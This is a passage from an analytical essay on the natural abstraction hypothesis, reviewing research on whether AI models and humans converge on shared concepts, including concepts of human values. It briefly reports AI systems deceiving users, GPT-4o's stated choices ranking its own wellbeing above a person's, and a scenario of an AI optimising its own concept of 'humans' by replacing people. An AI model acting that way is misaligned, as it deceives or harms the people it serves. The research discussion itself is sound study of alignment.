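A test also needs a rule for deciding whether two systems have the same concept. Some differences clearly don't matter. A commenter under *Abstractions are not Natural* observed that different cultures have measured length in metres, yards and cubits. The unit is a convention, but all these cultures have the concept of distance.

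Other cases are harder to judge because natural latents depend on the choice of variables, as with the video of the shop sign. Chan and colleagues give the example of two particles that are always either both to the left or both to the right of some point. If the variables are the two positions, each carries information about the other. Physicists also describe such particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them, and these two variables may carry no information about each other.

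A defender of the hypothesis can reply that physical influences are local, so a variable that describes one place is better than one that combines distant places. That rules out many strange descriptions of the world, but probably not the centre of mass, which is too useful to dismiss as contrived. If capable systems reliably learned different variables, defenders would have to explain why one choice is the natural one.

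A concept can also be present but hard to extract, like the bit that Bob stored as two. Cryptography provides a more extreme case, with functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Chan and colleagues point out that applying such a function to a variable preserves all the information in it, as long as no two inputs give the same output. If one model stored a concept and another stored its scrambled version, they would have converged according to information theory, but nobody could recover the concept from the second model. For alignment, that would be little better than not having the concept. A useful test would therefore limit how much computation can be used to translate between the models.

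Chan and colleagues also noted that no theorem showed that training or evolution leads systems to use natural abstractions. They added that there had been no major experiments almost two years after Wentworth announced the project. One of them later wrote that the critiques still applied. Many studies have since compared learned representations, but few were designed around Wentworth's criteria.

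### Possible findings and their consequences

The table lists six possible findings and how each would affect the three parts of the hypothesis.

| Finding | Abstractability | Human-compatibility | Convergence | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise: differences that depend on chance in training or analysis | No effect | No effect | No effect | The hypothesis doesn't require every detail of a model to be a natural concept |
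| Different subsets: each model has concepts that the other lacks | No effect | Against, if a model lacks everyday human concepts | Compatible, unless general-purpose models can't learn the missing concepts when they need them | Systems may need different parts of the same discrete set |
| Finer detail in one model | No effect | Compatible | Compatible, if the coarse concepts can be computed from the fine ones | The more detailed model still contains the shared summary |
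| Rival divisions of the same data | No effect | Against, for any model without the human division | Strongly against, if the models are general-purpose | Two summaries do the same job, and neither can be recovered from the other |
| A core that shrinks as capability grows | No effect | Against, if human concepts drop out | Strongly against | More general systems should use more of the natural abstractions |
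| A core shared by AI systems but not humans | Weak support | Strongly against | Support among AI systems, but against a claim about minds in general | The summaries that AI systems find useful are not the ones people use |

Comparing models provides little evidence for or against abstractability, which is a claim about physical systems. To refute it, one would have to show that predicting a typical system's distant effects requires nearly as much information as describing the system itself. Even strong convergence between models supports it only indirectly. *Reality and Practice* (2026), a philosophical response to Huh and colleagues, accepts that models are converging but points out that their theory describes convergence on how often things occur together in the data, a statistic that does not necessarily capture reality itself.

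The third finding is easy to confuse with the fourth. Suppose one model distinguishes 120 breeds of dog and another has only the concept "dog". If merging the 120 breeds gives exactly the second model's concept, the first model just has more detail. If the second model's category includes wolves, foxes and only some of the breeds, merging won't recover it, and the models may divide animals in conflicting ways.

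A shared core that shrinks only as a fraction of all concepts would not count against convergence. Suppose two small models have 200 concepts each and share 100 of them, while two larger models have 1,000 each and share 300. The shared fraction has fallen from 50% to 30%, but the number of shared concepts has tripled. It would count against the hypothesis if more capable models lost concepts that weaker models had shared and had no finer concepts from which to recover them.

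The last finding could also be true of some subjects and not others. According to a comment quoted under *Abstractions are not Natural*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky would not be surprised to find a concept of electrons in an AI system. But he expects much larger differences in concepts that depend on a mind's own workings, such as "easy to understand", because easiness isn't in the environment and the system may have nothing like effort. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* considers what would follow if the mismatch were general. An AI system that cared about "humans" would care about its own version of the concept, and might replace people with something that fitted that version and took fewer resources.

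### How close existing results come

Researchers have found plenty of divergence that looks like noise, such as unstable autoencoder features and dimensions with no visible pattern, although neither is always meaningless. They have probably also found networks that learn different subsets of the available abstractions. Chan and colleagues cite Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), who trained networks to combine the elements of mathematical groups. The networks learned different representations, and in different orders, even with the same architecture and order of training data. A finite group has a limited number of basic building blocks that a network could use, so these networks may have learned different subsets of them. If so, the result fits Wentworth's version of the hypothesis, though it counts against the stronger claim that all networks learn the same features.

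Missing detail in captions accounts for some of the disagreement between vision and language models. The rest could mean that the models divide the world in competing ways, or that they have the same concepts but weight them differently, as with the black and white dogs and cats. Only competing divisions would count against the hypothesis, and similarity scores can't distinguish them from differences in weighting.

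Nobody has yet established a case of rival divisions. Researchers could look for one among models that fit their training data equally well but respond differently to new inputs. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) found such differences between training runs of the language model BERT. However, different behaviour doesn't prove that either run lacks the other's concepts, because a model can represent a distinction without using it. To establish a rival division, researchers would have to show that a flexible decoder with a reasonable amount of computation can't recover one run's summary from the other's.

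There is no good evidence that the core shrinks as models become more capable, since the decline among the LLaMA-1 models may come from the search over layers. But the core doesn't reliably grow either, based on the vision models that Mahner and colleagues compared and the galaxy images that Duraphe and colleagues used. A flat trend fits poorly with the natural abstraction hypothesis, which predicts that more general systems will use more of the same concepts, but model size and classification accuracy are poor measures of generality.

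The existing results come closest to a core that AI systems share and humans don't. For example, many vision networks rely more on texture than on shape, and they respond differently from humans to faces, bodies and places. These differences would count heavily against human-compatibility if they also appeared in systems that pass an independent test of generality. For now, a defender can reply that these networks are narrow and that their reliance on texture depends on how researchers train them.

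## Does agreement on ordinary cases survive unusual inputs and strong optimisation?

Most of the comparisons so far used ordinary inputs, such as photographs of common objects and their human-written captions. Two models can agree on nearly all of these and still disagree about an input that someone built to separate them. Even a small periphery can therefore matter greatly if an AI system searches for whatever scores highest on its own version of a concept.

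### Two scores that correlate at 0.98

In an invented example, a person and a model both score things by how well they fit some concept. Each thing has two independent properties, c and p, with equal variance. The person's score is c − 0.1p, and the model's is c + 0.1p. The scores have a correlation of 0.99/1.01, or about 0.98, so anyone who compared them on ordinary cases would conclude that the model had learned the person's concept.

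Even strong selection among ordinary cases is harmless here. If both properties follow a bell curve and the model picks the highest-scoring of a million cases, its choice will typically be about 4.9 standard deviations above average by its own score and about 4.8 by the person's.

The result is very different if the model can change c and p itself, and the same effort moves p twenty times as far as c. Starting from c = p = 0, it can reach any point where c² + (p/20)² ≤ R², with R as the limit on its effort. The model's score is highest at c = 0.45R and p = 17.9R, where it is 2.24R. The person's score there is −1.34R, which is worse than if the model had done nothing.

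If both properties were equally easy to change, the person's score would rise to 0.99R. If the same effort changed p ten times as much as the other property, the score would be zero, and if p were even easier to change, it would be negative. The correlation is 0.98 in every case, so we can't use it to judge whether optimisation is safe. That depends on how easily an optimiser can move in the direction where the two concepts differ. The same would hold if the score measured something like goodness.

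Images have many such directions. A small colour photograph, 224 pixels on each side, has about 150,000 values. An optimiser can change each of them independently, including in combinations that no camera would produce.

### Unfamiliar images

A milder test uses unusual images without optimising them. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, trained pairs of image classifiers with the same architecture but different random seeds. They compared each pair on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on 17 altered sets, including sketches, silhouettes, false colours and added noise. At each layer, they found the rotation or reflection that best aligned the two networks' activations, then measured how well the activations matched.

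The early layers matched about as well on the altered images as on ordinary ones, but the deeper layers matched less well. Kapoor and colleagues describe this divergence as proportional to the shift in the images. More precisely, they found that the deeper layers matched worst on the image sets where the networks were least accurate, while how well the early layers matched was barely related to accuracy.

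The likely reason is that early layers respond to edges and textures, which occur in any image, while later layers respond to the categories the network has learned. If so, agreement is least stable for the concepts that matter most to the natural abstraction hypothesis. But a network that can't recognise a dog from its silhouette is more or less guessing, and two networks may guess differently without having different concepts of a dog, which fits the view that good representations resemble each other more than errors do.

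Models sometimes agree even on unfamiliar inputs. The materials models that Edamadaka and colleagues compared agreed closely on unfamiliar molecules but predicted them poorly. Agreement on such inputs is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the models' predictions are accurate.

Kapoor and colleagues also found that nearly all the agreement between networks appears during the first pass through the training data, long before accuracy peaks. They attribute this agreement mainly to the networks' shared inputs and architecture rather than to the solution the networks eventually reach. Agreement that depends on shared inputs could well weaken when the inputs change.

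### Images that match for only one network

In vision science, metamers are physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made the equivalent for neural networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They recorded a network's activations at one layer for a natural image, then adjusted the pixels of a random noise image until it produced nearly the same activations. The activations at all later layers then match too, so the network assigns both images to the same category.

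In the two-score illustration, if p rises by 10 and c falls by 1, the model's score stays the same while the person's falls by 2. A metamer likewise shows what a model ignores.

People sorted these images into 16 categories. They could usually recognise metamers from early layers, which closely resembled the original photographs. They did little better than chance on metamers from the last layers of all ten standard networks in the first experiments, and many of those images looked like noise. Results were similar for networks trained without category labels and for two speech-recognition networks, whose late-layer metamers sounded like noise.

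The networks' preference for texture over shape doesn't explain why these metamers are hard to recognise. Feather and colleagues also tested networks that rely more on shape because they were trained on images with misleading textures, and the metamers from those networks were just as hard to recognise.

Other networks also generally failed to recognise a standard network's late-layer metamers. Across models and layers, people recognised a network's metamers about as well as other networks did. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network has idiosyncratic invariances, meaning that it ignores some changes its task doesn't require it to ignore. The periphery therefore includes what a model fails to represent as well as any extra features it has.

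Comparisons that use only natural photographs can easily miss such differences, because the photographs may hardly vary in the directions that one network ignores. Across 26 vision models, standard scores for predicting brain activity did not correlate significantly with how well people recognised the models' metamers. People may have idiosyncratic invariances too, but nobody can yet optimise an image against a person's brain in the same way.

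These results partly support the core-and-periphery reading, because people and most networks agree that the noise doesn't show a dog, and only one network differs. If each network's oddities are unique to it, matching several networks at once should remove many of them. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (Lukas, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) tested this with four convolutional networks, which process images through small local filters. About 25 other networks classified the resulting late-layer metamers correctly 42% of the time on average, compared with usually below 20% in earlier experiments.

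The method worked much less well with vision transformers, which can combine information from distant parts of an image at every layer. Metamers matched to four ordinary transformers looked unnatural and were hard for other networks to recognise. Metamers from adversarially trained transformers looked natural, but other networks still often misclassified them. Some oddities may therefore be shared by a whole type of architecture, in which case matching more networks of that type won't remove them.

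In *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026) tested this with 80 networks from 15 architecture families. They fitted each network to predict people's brain responses in two visual areas. For each family, they made images that left its predicted responses nearly unchanged, and measured how much the other families' predictions changed. On their scale, 0 means no change and 1 means the average difference between two unrelated photographs.

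The average change was 0.087 within a family and 0.413 between families. Some gap is inevitable, because the optimiser worked directly on the networks in the within-family comparison, but 0.413 is large for models fitted to the same brain data. The pattern of changes between families was also nearly the same for different sets of target images (reliability 0.977), so these differences are systematic, even though a change that one family does not respond to may look like noise.

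The search method also affects which invariances researchers find. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a search that doesn't rely on the network's gradients, which measure how each pixel affects its activations. For standard networks, this search found images that differed more from the original photographs than metamers did, yet other networks recognised them far better than late-layer metamers. A standard network can thus be insensitive both to large changes that preserve an object and to changes that turn it into noise. Metamers prove that the second kind of insensitivity exists, but they don't show how much of the network's overall insensitivity is of that kind.

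### Adversarial changes that people can interpret

An adversarial example is the reverse of a metamer. A small alteration that a person barely notices makes the network assign the image to a different category. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) explains such examples as a mismatch between how people classify images and how a network learns to classify them from labelled images. Ordinary tests can confirm that the two agree on most cases, but checking whether they agree on all cases requires a search for exceptions.

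Fort and Lakshminarayanan tried to reduce the mismatch by imitating some features of human vision. People recognise a cat from near and far, and while their eyes are moving. Their classifier therefore receives each image at four resolutions at once, from 32 pixels across down to 4, with small random shifts, noise and colour changes. It also combines predictions from several layers, because an attack on the last layer usually leaves the middle layers' predictions intact.

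Large changes to an image, optimised to alter this classifier's answer, made sense to people. The optimiser turned a pear into an apple by adding an edge that divided the fruit into two apples. It turned a cloud into a mountain by drawing a dark outline and using the white areas as snow, and an elephant into a dinosaur by making it green and spiky. The same procedure usually produces noise-like patterns with a standard network.

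They also started from plain grey images and optimised them towards a category. When they optimised an image until their own classifier labelled it "apple", a standard network and a leading adversarially trained one also labelled it an apple. Images optimised against either of those two networks got the intended label only from that network. We would expect this if the extra constraint had moved their classifier's concept of an apple closer to the shared core, but they show this comparison for only two categories.

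However, part of the apparent improvement came from a weak search for inputs that fool the classifiers. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, attacked classifiers trained with the published code, changing each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 255. A standard set of attacks had left the classifiers 62% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 48% accurate on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories. The new attacks reduced these accuracies to 11% and 14%.

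The classifier's randomness and the way it combined layers made it hard for an optimiser to tell which changes to an image would fool it. Zhang and colleagues averaged over many random draws and first attacked a simpler version that took the mean of the layers' predictions. The images they found also fooled the full classifier. Some of the successful changes looked meaningful, such as one that made a cat more like a dog, but others didn't.

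In the two-score illustration, the new design may have made p harder to change, but not hard enough to stop a strong optimiser. The meaningful changes are good evidence that a suitable constraint can shrink the periphery. They don't show that the remaining periphery is safe, because a stronger optimiser found changes that a weaker one had missed.

Other constraints help too. Feather and colleagues modified a network to avoid aliasing, the distortion caused by shrinking an image without smoothing it first. Metamers from its middle layers became much easier for people and other networks to recognise, though those from its last layers hardly improved. This dependence on design fits the convergent abstraction hypothesis. A defender of natural abstractions could reply that any creature that moves around sees objects at several sizes, so a capable system would normally face this constraint anyway.

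### Do robust networks become more alike?

Adversarial training is the most common way to make a classifier robust. An optimiser repeatedly finds small changes to the inputs that fool the network, and the network learns to give the correct answer anyway. Feather and colleagues found that this made metamers easier for both people and other networks to recognise, though metamers from late layers were still harder to recognise than natural images. They infer that adversarial training removes some idiosyncratic invariances. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) also found that adversarial training made networks trained with different learning methods more alike.

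In 2022, Jones, Springer and colleagues made the stronger claim that robust networks learn similar representations whatever their architecture or starting weights, so that "if you've trained one, you've trained them all". If this were generally true, strong optimisation during training would make networks' representations more similar, and much of the periphery would be a defect that better training could remove.

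Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) found in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* that this is only partly right. They altered a photograph of one category until a network represented it almost like a photograph of another. More robust networks agreed more often about one another's altered images. On ImageNet, they also represented ordinary photographs more similarly by all four measures. On two smaller datasets, only the measure based on nearest neighbours clearly showed this trend.

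The robust networks' predictions on ordinary photographs agreed less often than those of standard networks. Their representations were about as similar for photographs on which two networks disagreed as for the rest, so the representations don't seem to be the cause. When Klabunde and colleagues trained a new last layer for each robust network, the networks agreed more often than either the original robust networks or the standard ones. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to come from the last layers, which draw the boundaries between concepts in different places within a largely shared representation.

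Networks that become more alike don't necessarily become more like animals or people either. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) compared networks with recordings from two macaques viewing 3,200 images of objects in eight categories. For each pair of categories, such as boats and cars, they found the direction in each network's or monkey's activity that best separated the two. They then checked whether, for example, the boats that were most car-like for a network were also the most car-like for a monkey.

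| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The two monkeys | 0.57 |
| Standard networks and monkeys | 0.29 |
| Adversarially trained networks and monkeys | 0.27 |
| Networks trained on larger datasets and monkeys | 0.24 |
| Adversarially trained networks with each other | 0.69 |

The adversarially trained networks had become more like each other than the two monkeys were like each other, but they had not become more like the monkeys. Similar training procedures may have contributed to the resemblance between the networks. The exact figures are uncertain because the data cover only 100 neurons in each of two monkeys. Still, AI systems seem to share a core that primates don't.

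This is compatible with the improvement in metamers, because the two tests measure different things. A network may stop classifying noise as dogs and still differ from a monkey about which boats look most like cars.

### Does greater capability help?

The opposing view is that these mismatches occur in weak models and that more capable models will agree more closely. The best evidence for this is still the rise in neighbour overlap with model size, because Shi and colleagues leave open whether the overall arrangement converges. Usama and Chang, who studied language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, consider their results a limit on the Platonic hypothesis rather than a refutation. But these studies didn't use inputs optimised to make the models differ, so they can't show whether the agreement would survive such inputs.

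Studies that look beyond agreement on ordinary cases are less encouraging. Feather and colleagues tested five networks trained on larger datasets, and people still couldn't recognise their late-layer metamers. Across 26 vision models, those that did better on sketches, silhouettes and other unusual images didn't have more recognisable metamers (the correlations on two benchmarks were −0.16 and −0.17). Qian and colleagues found that the more accurate a standard network was on ImageNet, the less it resembled the monkeys, with a correlation of −0.70.

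However, most of these networks only classify images, and they are far less capable than current general-purpose models. A direct test would be to create metamers and adversarial examples for general-purpose models of increasing capability, using an equally strong optimiser for each, and ask people and the other models to classify them. If the opposing view is right, images on which one model disagrees with people and the other models should become steadily harder to find as capability increases.

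## Do human values lie in the shared part?

Most of the comparisons so far concerned things like dogs, molecules and galaxies, but alignment depends on what people value. "Sharing human values" can mean at least three things, and a system could share them in one sense but not the others.

A system may represent the things people care about, such as children, friendship, privacy and pain. It may also have a concept of human values, which includes how much people care about each of these things and what they would give up for it. And those values may motivate the system to protect what people care about. A competent con artist knows that a victim loves her grandchildren and how much she would pay to help them, and uses both facts to rob her.

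### Wentworth on the inputs to values

In the 2020 essay *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth asked whether ordinary training could produce an aligned system without any special method. The essay starts with an imaginary molecule-by-molecule simulation of several people. The simulation predicts everything they do, so it must contain all the information about what they value. But nobody could read their values off it or tell another system to pursue them. Wentworth calls doing either "pointing to" values, and considers it harder than learning them.

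The same is true of trees, since a simulated forest includes no labels showing which molecules make up a tree. Yet networks trained only to predict often represent trees very simply, with one neuron or one direction. Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction.

Human values look less natural than trees, because evolution assembled them from whatever happened to help our ancestors reproduce. Wentworth replies that a tree's biology is just as haphazard, yet "tree" still summarises what you can learn about distant trees from one tree, and "human" does the same for people. Values would then be part of the information in "human", as a branching pattern is part of the information in "tree".

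Wentworth gave a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would end up with a simple representation of human values. If they did, he gave a 10–20% chance that further training would make a system act on it. That training would use data about what people want, such as ratings, which record what raters approve of rather than what people value. A system that modelled the raters exactly would score best. But if the data is noisy and the network already has a simple representation of values, training might settle on that representation because it is easier to use. The data would have to be accurate enough to favour human values over other targets but still noisy enough to hide the raters' quirks, and Wentworth concedes that such data may not exist.

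Multiplying the two estimates gives 7–14%, and Wentworth gave the whole path about a 10% chance of working in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. Most of his doubt was therefore about motivation.

Wentworth later said that the essay had blurred an important distinction between human values and their inputs, the things people care about. He endorses the claim that the inputs are natural abstractions, and he raised his estimate for this, together with the natural abstraction hypothesis itself, to at least 85%. He is agnostic about whether human values themselves are a natural abstraction, mainly because values can differ so widely between distant cultures. He thinks niceness and cooperation are better candidates, though they may be natural only in an environment made up mostly of human minds.

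One argument for the narrower claim is that people care about the world, not just their experience of it. A parent wants her child to be safe, and a convincing illusion of safety would not satisfy her. "Child" and "safe" are concepts in her mind, so her wish makes sense only if they refer to something in the world that other minds could also find.

In a reply to Wentworth, a commenter distinguished two senses in which human values could be natural. Most alien civilisations would have the concept of a sphere without meeting us. Few would come up with the exact shape of the human body on their own, but any that dealt with people would soon need a concept of it. The commenter thought that human values are unlike the sphere and probably like the body. If so, a system that models people will represent their values, but it won't arrive at those values on its own. That would help researchers who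 plan to find the concept inside a system and make it the system's goal, but not anyone who hopes that capable systems will adopt human values by themselves.

### Yudkowsky on concepts that depend on the mind

In the comment about electrons mentioned earlier, under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky also places concepts about possible actions between physical concepts and what he calls reflective ones, which depend on a mind's own workings. For example, a doorknob is something to turn only for a creature with hands. He expects an AI system's concepts about possible actions to match ours less well than its physical concepts do, but better than its reflective ones.

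Yudkowsky considers human values heavily reflective. Others in the discussion illustrated this by noting that people value feeling certain ways and having some control over their own future as ends in themselves. By contrast, the goal of a robot built to minimise the amount of blue in the universe hardly refers to the robot. Wentworth disagrees with Yudkowsky about how much concepts will differ, but gives a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right.

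The best reply is that a concept can depend on human minds and still be useful to any system that has to predict humans. Another commenter under the same essay argued that an efficient model of human behaviour would include variables for what people are trying to achieve, and probably for what they would want after more thought, just as knowing the right answer to a calculation makes it easier to predict students' mistakes. This is a convincing reason to expect such a system to learn the concept of human values, but not to expect those values to motivate it. The commenter also saw little reason to expect the system's own goals to resemble the values it represents.

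Yudkowsky and Wentworth agree more about motivation than about concepts. Yudkowsky doubts that current training methods can reliably aim a system at any goal its builders intend, even if the system has a suitable concept. Wentworth shares this doubt and hopes for a different method of setting the goal.

Language models are a poor test of Yudkowsky's division, because people have written about effort, regret and pain at least as much as about electrons. Similarly, *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* counters the expectation that AI systems will be alien by pointing out that their early training concentrates on a vast amount of human content. A language model may therefore share our reflective concepts even if a mind that had learned about the world differently would not.

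### Is goodness natural or only convergent?

The essay that proposed the convergent abstraction hypothesis applies its distinction to moral concepts. Some people who have used Claude Opus 3, Anthropic's language model, believe that training gave it a general and possibly natural concept of good. If the concept is natural, further training should not easily dislodge it, and handing decisions over to AI systems would be safer. Efforts to align these systems could even do harm by replacing goodness with their developers' narrower aims.

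Models might instead converge on the concept only within a narrow range of training methods and data. A model's concept of goodness could then diverge from ours under strong optimisation, like the two scores that correlated at 0.98. More reinforcement learning would be risky, and so would letting a model refine its own values over many rounds. The essay leaves open which possibility is true. A model's good behaviour in ordinary conversations can't settle the question, because we would expect it in either case.

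Commenters on the essay disagreed about where the concept of goodness comes from. One argued that moral instincts are adaptations to life in large groups of mostly unrelated primates, so the concept may be common to all human cultures but foreign to an intelligent species that lived like ants. Another replied that instincts and concepts are separate, since people have concepts of complete selfishness and complete altruism without being completely selfish or altruistic. On that view, a mind without our instincts could still have our concept of goodness.

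In *Dialogue*, a 2026 exchange, the AI safety researcher known as davidad argued that the leading models had grasped a natural abstraction of good between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. He suggested that the most efficient way for a system to gain strategic skill is to learn all human concepts, including moral ones, and correct their inconsistencies. He conceded that models still often deceive their users, and compared them to a student who understands calculus but makes mistakes in an exam. *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* reports his view that some models are already close enough to goodness that further reflection would probably keep them beneficial.

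His opponent, Gabriel Alfour, replied that neither people nor models have found such an abstraction. Human moral judgement works in situations close to everyday experience but fails badly in unfamiliar ones. Models give contradictory answers to moral questions depending on the prompt. Alfour argued that anyone who had discovered goodness should be able to say which constitutions are better, or what an entity with power over everyone else ought to do.

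Both arguments have gaps. Davidad's confidence grew out of long conversations with the models, which are weak evidence because models adapt to the person they are talking to. Alfour's test is very demanding. People had a useful concept of heat long before they could answer hard questions about it, and a model that has a concept could still give contradictory answers if it applies the concept unreliably.

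The word "good" may also be the wrong target. In his 2025 essay *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, Wentworth distinguished a person's values from goodness. He identifies values roughly by the longing people feel when they imagine something, and uses "goodness" for the messages people spread about what others should value. The two overlap but can differ. For example, many societies have taught gay men that their desires were wrong, usually without changing those desires. Language models learn from text, which contains many such messages, so they could have a much better concept of goodness in this sense than of people's values.

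Commenters objected that the line is less clear than this. A girl may sincerely love a style of dress she picked up from celebrities, and Wentworth agreed that a norm becomes part of someone's values once it produces the longing by itself. Another commenter was committed to helping sick friends but felt only annoyance at the thought of doing their shopping. If people can't agree on whether that commitment is a value, there may be several concepts of human values for a model to learn rather than one.

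### Moral foundations inside language models

Two studies from 2026 looked for moral concepts in the activations of language models. Both used moral foundations theory, the psychological theory that moral judgement draws on several distinct concerns. These are usually care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and some versions add liberty.

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied seven models from four families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They tested each model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. For each moral foundation, they gave the models about 200 short scenarios. At each layer, they subtracted the average activation for other scenarios from the average for that foundation's scenarios, which gave a direction for the foundation. They then checked whether Reddit posts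 that people had labelled with a foundation lay further along its direction than comparison posts.

The directions separated the posts for all five foundations in each of the seven models without post-training, so the models acquired these distinctions by learning to predict text. But the separation was modest, at 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. If both groups of scores follow bell curves of equal width, a labelled post scores higher than a comparison post about 55% of the time at the low end of that range and 69% at the high end, compared with 50% by chance. These figures are somewhat inflated because they come from each model's best layer.

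Post-training made care more separable in Llama-3.1-8B and sanctity more separable in Mistral-7B, but made all five foundations less separable in Qwen2.5-7B.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether the directions affect what models write, by steering each model along them while it filled in a standard moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 cases, the answers moved in proportion to the strength of the steering. Post-training made Mistral about twenty times as sensitive to steering and the Qwen models two to four times less sensitive. Some of the directions also shifted answers about politics as psychologists would expect, with loyalty, authority and sanctity tending to go with conservatism.

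Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, studied how the directions relate to each other in three models from the OLMo family. For each of six foundations, Reblitz-Richardson trained a classifier on 32 pairs of sentences, each with one moral sentence and one neutral sentence of similar length and topic. The classifier's weights give the direction that best separates the model's representations of the two kinds of sentence.

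The six directions span five effective dimensions at every layer. If models only registered that a text was about morality, the directions would nearly coincide, so the result rules out a single moral dimension. It shows nothing more, because five is the most that six directions can span once their average is subtracted, and Reblitz-Richardson points out that six random directions would also span five.

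The angles between the moral directions are more informative. In the smallest model, the directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.26, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average for six non-moral concepts, such as tense and grammaticality, was 0.013 in the same test. The moral directions therefore have something in common besides the contrast with neutral text. It could be emotion, since moral sentences tend to be emotional, but the study did not test for that.

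Moral foundations theory also predicts two groups, with care, fairness and liberty in one and loyalty, authority and sanctity in the other. Reblitz-Richardson did not find these groups. The most consistent pairing was care with sanctity, which the theory puts in different groups. However, there are only ten ways to divide six foundations into two groups of three, so the test could not have reached the usual level of significance whatever the data.

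Neither study shows that the foundations are the natural way to divide morality, because the researchers chose the categories in advance and a classifier can find a direction for almost any category that affects the wording of a text. When Reblitz-Richardson let an algorithm group the moral sentences by their activations alone, the groups barely matched the foundations (0.032 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match). So the foundations, though easy to read from the activations, are not what mainly distinguishes one moral sentence from another.

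Reblitz-Richardson also derived the directions from 30 scenarios written by psychologists, using the largest of the three models. The two versions of each foundation's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.07 to 0.21. By the same method, the directions for different foundations derived from the original sentences had an average similarity of 0.41. Directions for different foundations from the same material were therefore more alike, on average, than directions for the same foundation from different material. With five scenarios per foundation, much of this could be noise. But if one model's direction for care depends this much on the sentences used to derive it, a difference between two models' directions would be hard to interpret.

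The studies also provide little evidence about convergence between independent learners. All three OLMo models come from one developer and learned from similar text. The models Yu and colleagues compared come from several developers, but all learned from human writing about right and wrong.

### Do the preferences of different models converge?

A model can represent fairness without giving it any weight when it chooses, so *Utility Engineering* (2025) measured choices. It asked models which outcome they preferred in each of many pairs, then fitted a utility to each outcome, a number that is higher the more often the model chooses that outcome. One model's preferences can then be compared with another's by comparing their utilities.

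The lists became more similar as models did better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The paper's tentative explanation is overlapping training data. If that is right, this is convergence in the weaker sense, which doesn't imply that the preferences are natural.

Measurement noise may also explain part of the trend. The same paper found that weaker models' choices fit a utility function less well, so their lists contain more noise. If two models' true preferences have a correlation of 0.9 and noise makes up half the variance in each list, the measured correlation will be 0.45. If noise makes up only a tenth, it will be 0.81. More capable models would then appear to converge even if their true preferences were no more alike than those of weaker models.

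The models may not be converging on what people value. *Utility Engineering* estimated how many lives in one country a model treats as equal to one life in another. GPT-4o's choices implied that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life, and that its own wellbeing mattered more than a middle-class American's. Few people would endorse this ranking, although the exact ratio depends heavily on the paper's assumption that utility rises with the logarithm of the number of lives, which turns a fixed gap in utility into a multiple in lives.

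Other work finds less convergence, or different reasons for it:

| Study | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) | Preferences among travel destinations in models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters | Correlations between the three sizes were near zero |
| *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) | Film preferences in four model families | Larger models favoured acclaimed films more in every family, but the pattern differed between families |
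| *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) | Preferences among countries when developers deploy a model in different contexts | The rankings changed with the context |
| *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) | Values reflected in the behaviour of AI agents | Models had a common profile, with differences in one or two values each |

The film study shows how convergence can mislead. In the OpenAI and Mistral families, larger models chose acclaimed but obscure films more often, probably because they know more about them, while their preference for well-known films stayed flat. So two models can come to prefer the same things because both have learned what critics wrote.

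The scores in *Agent-ValueBench* show what a common profile with local differences looks like. These are six of the fourteen values for three models from different developers:

| Value | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 | GLM 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty to family | 7.8 | 8.0 | 8.2 |
| Responsibility | 6.8 | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| Creativity | 5.3 | 7.2 | 7.7 |
| Concern for the environment | 5.0 | 7.1 | 6.2 |
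| Independence | 5.6 | 4.9 | 3.6 |
| Privacy | 2.3 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

The three profiles correlate at 0.78 to 0.89 across all fourteen values, but they can still differ on particular trade-offs. For example, Claude Haiku and GLM could give quite different help to a user whose independence conflicted with a creative project.

### Preferences that do not motivate

A model's stated preferences need not affect what it does elsewhere. In *Utility Engineering*, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time when they answered questions freely, such as which painting to save from a fire, but these answers are also only stated preferences.

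Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, used a stricter test. They gave models essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations to write, and as a reward for good work offered outcomes that the models had ranked highly. Independent AI judges rated the results blind. Zhou and Ackerman concluded that coherent preferences in choice tasks are not evidence that those preferences motivate a model in other settings.

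*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found a similar gap between models' stated values and their choices. Ten leading models answered a standard values questionnaire and then chose actions in 3,000 realistic dilemmas. Their choices reflected almost identical value profiles, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair of models. But the correlation between a model's questionnaire answers and its choices averaged only 0.32. It was 0.41 for the 47 people who took part, so this inconsistency isn't specific to models.

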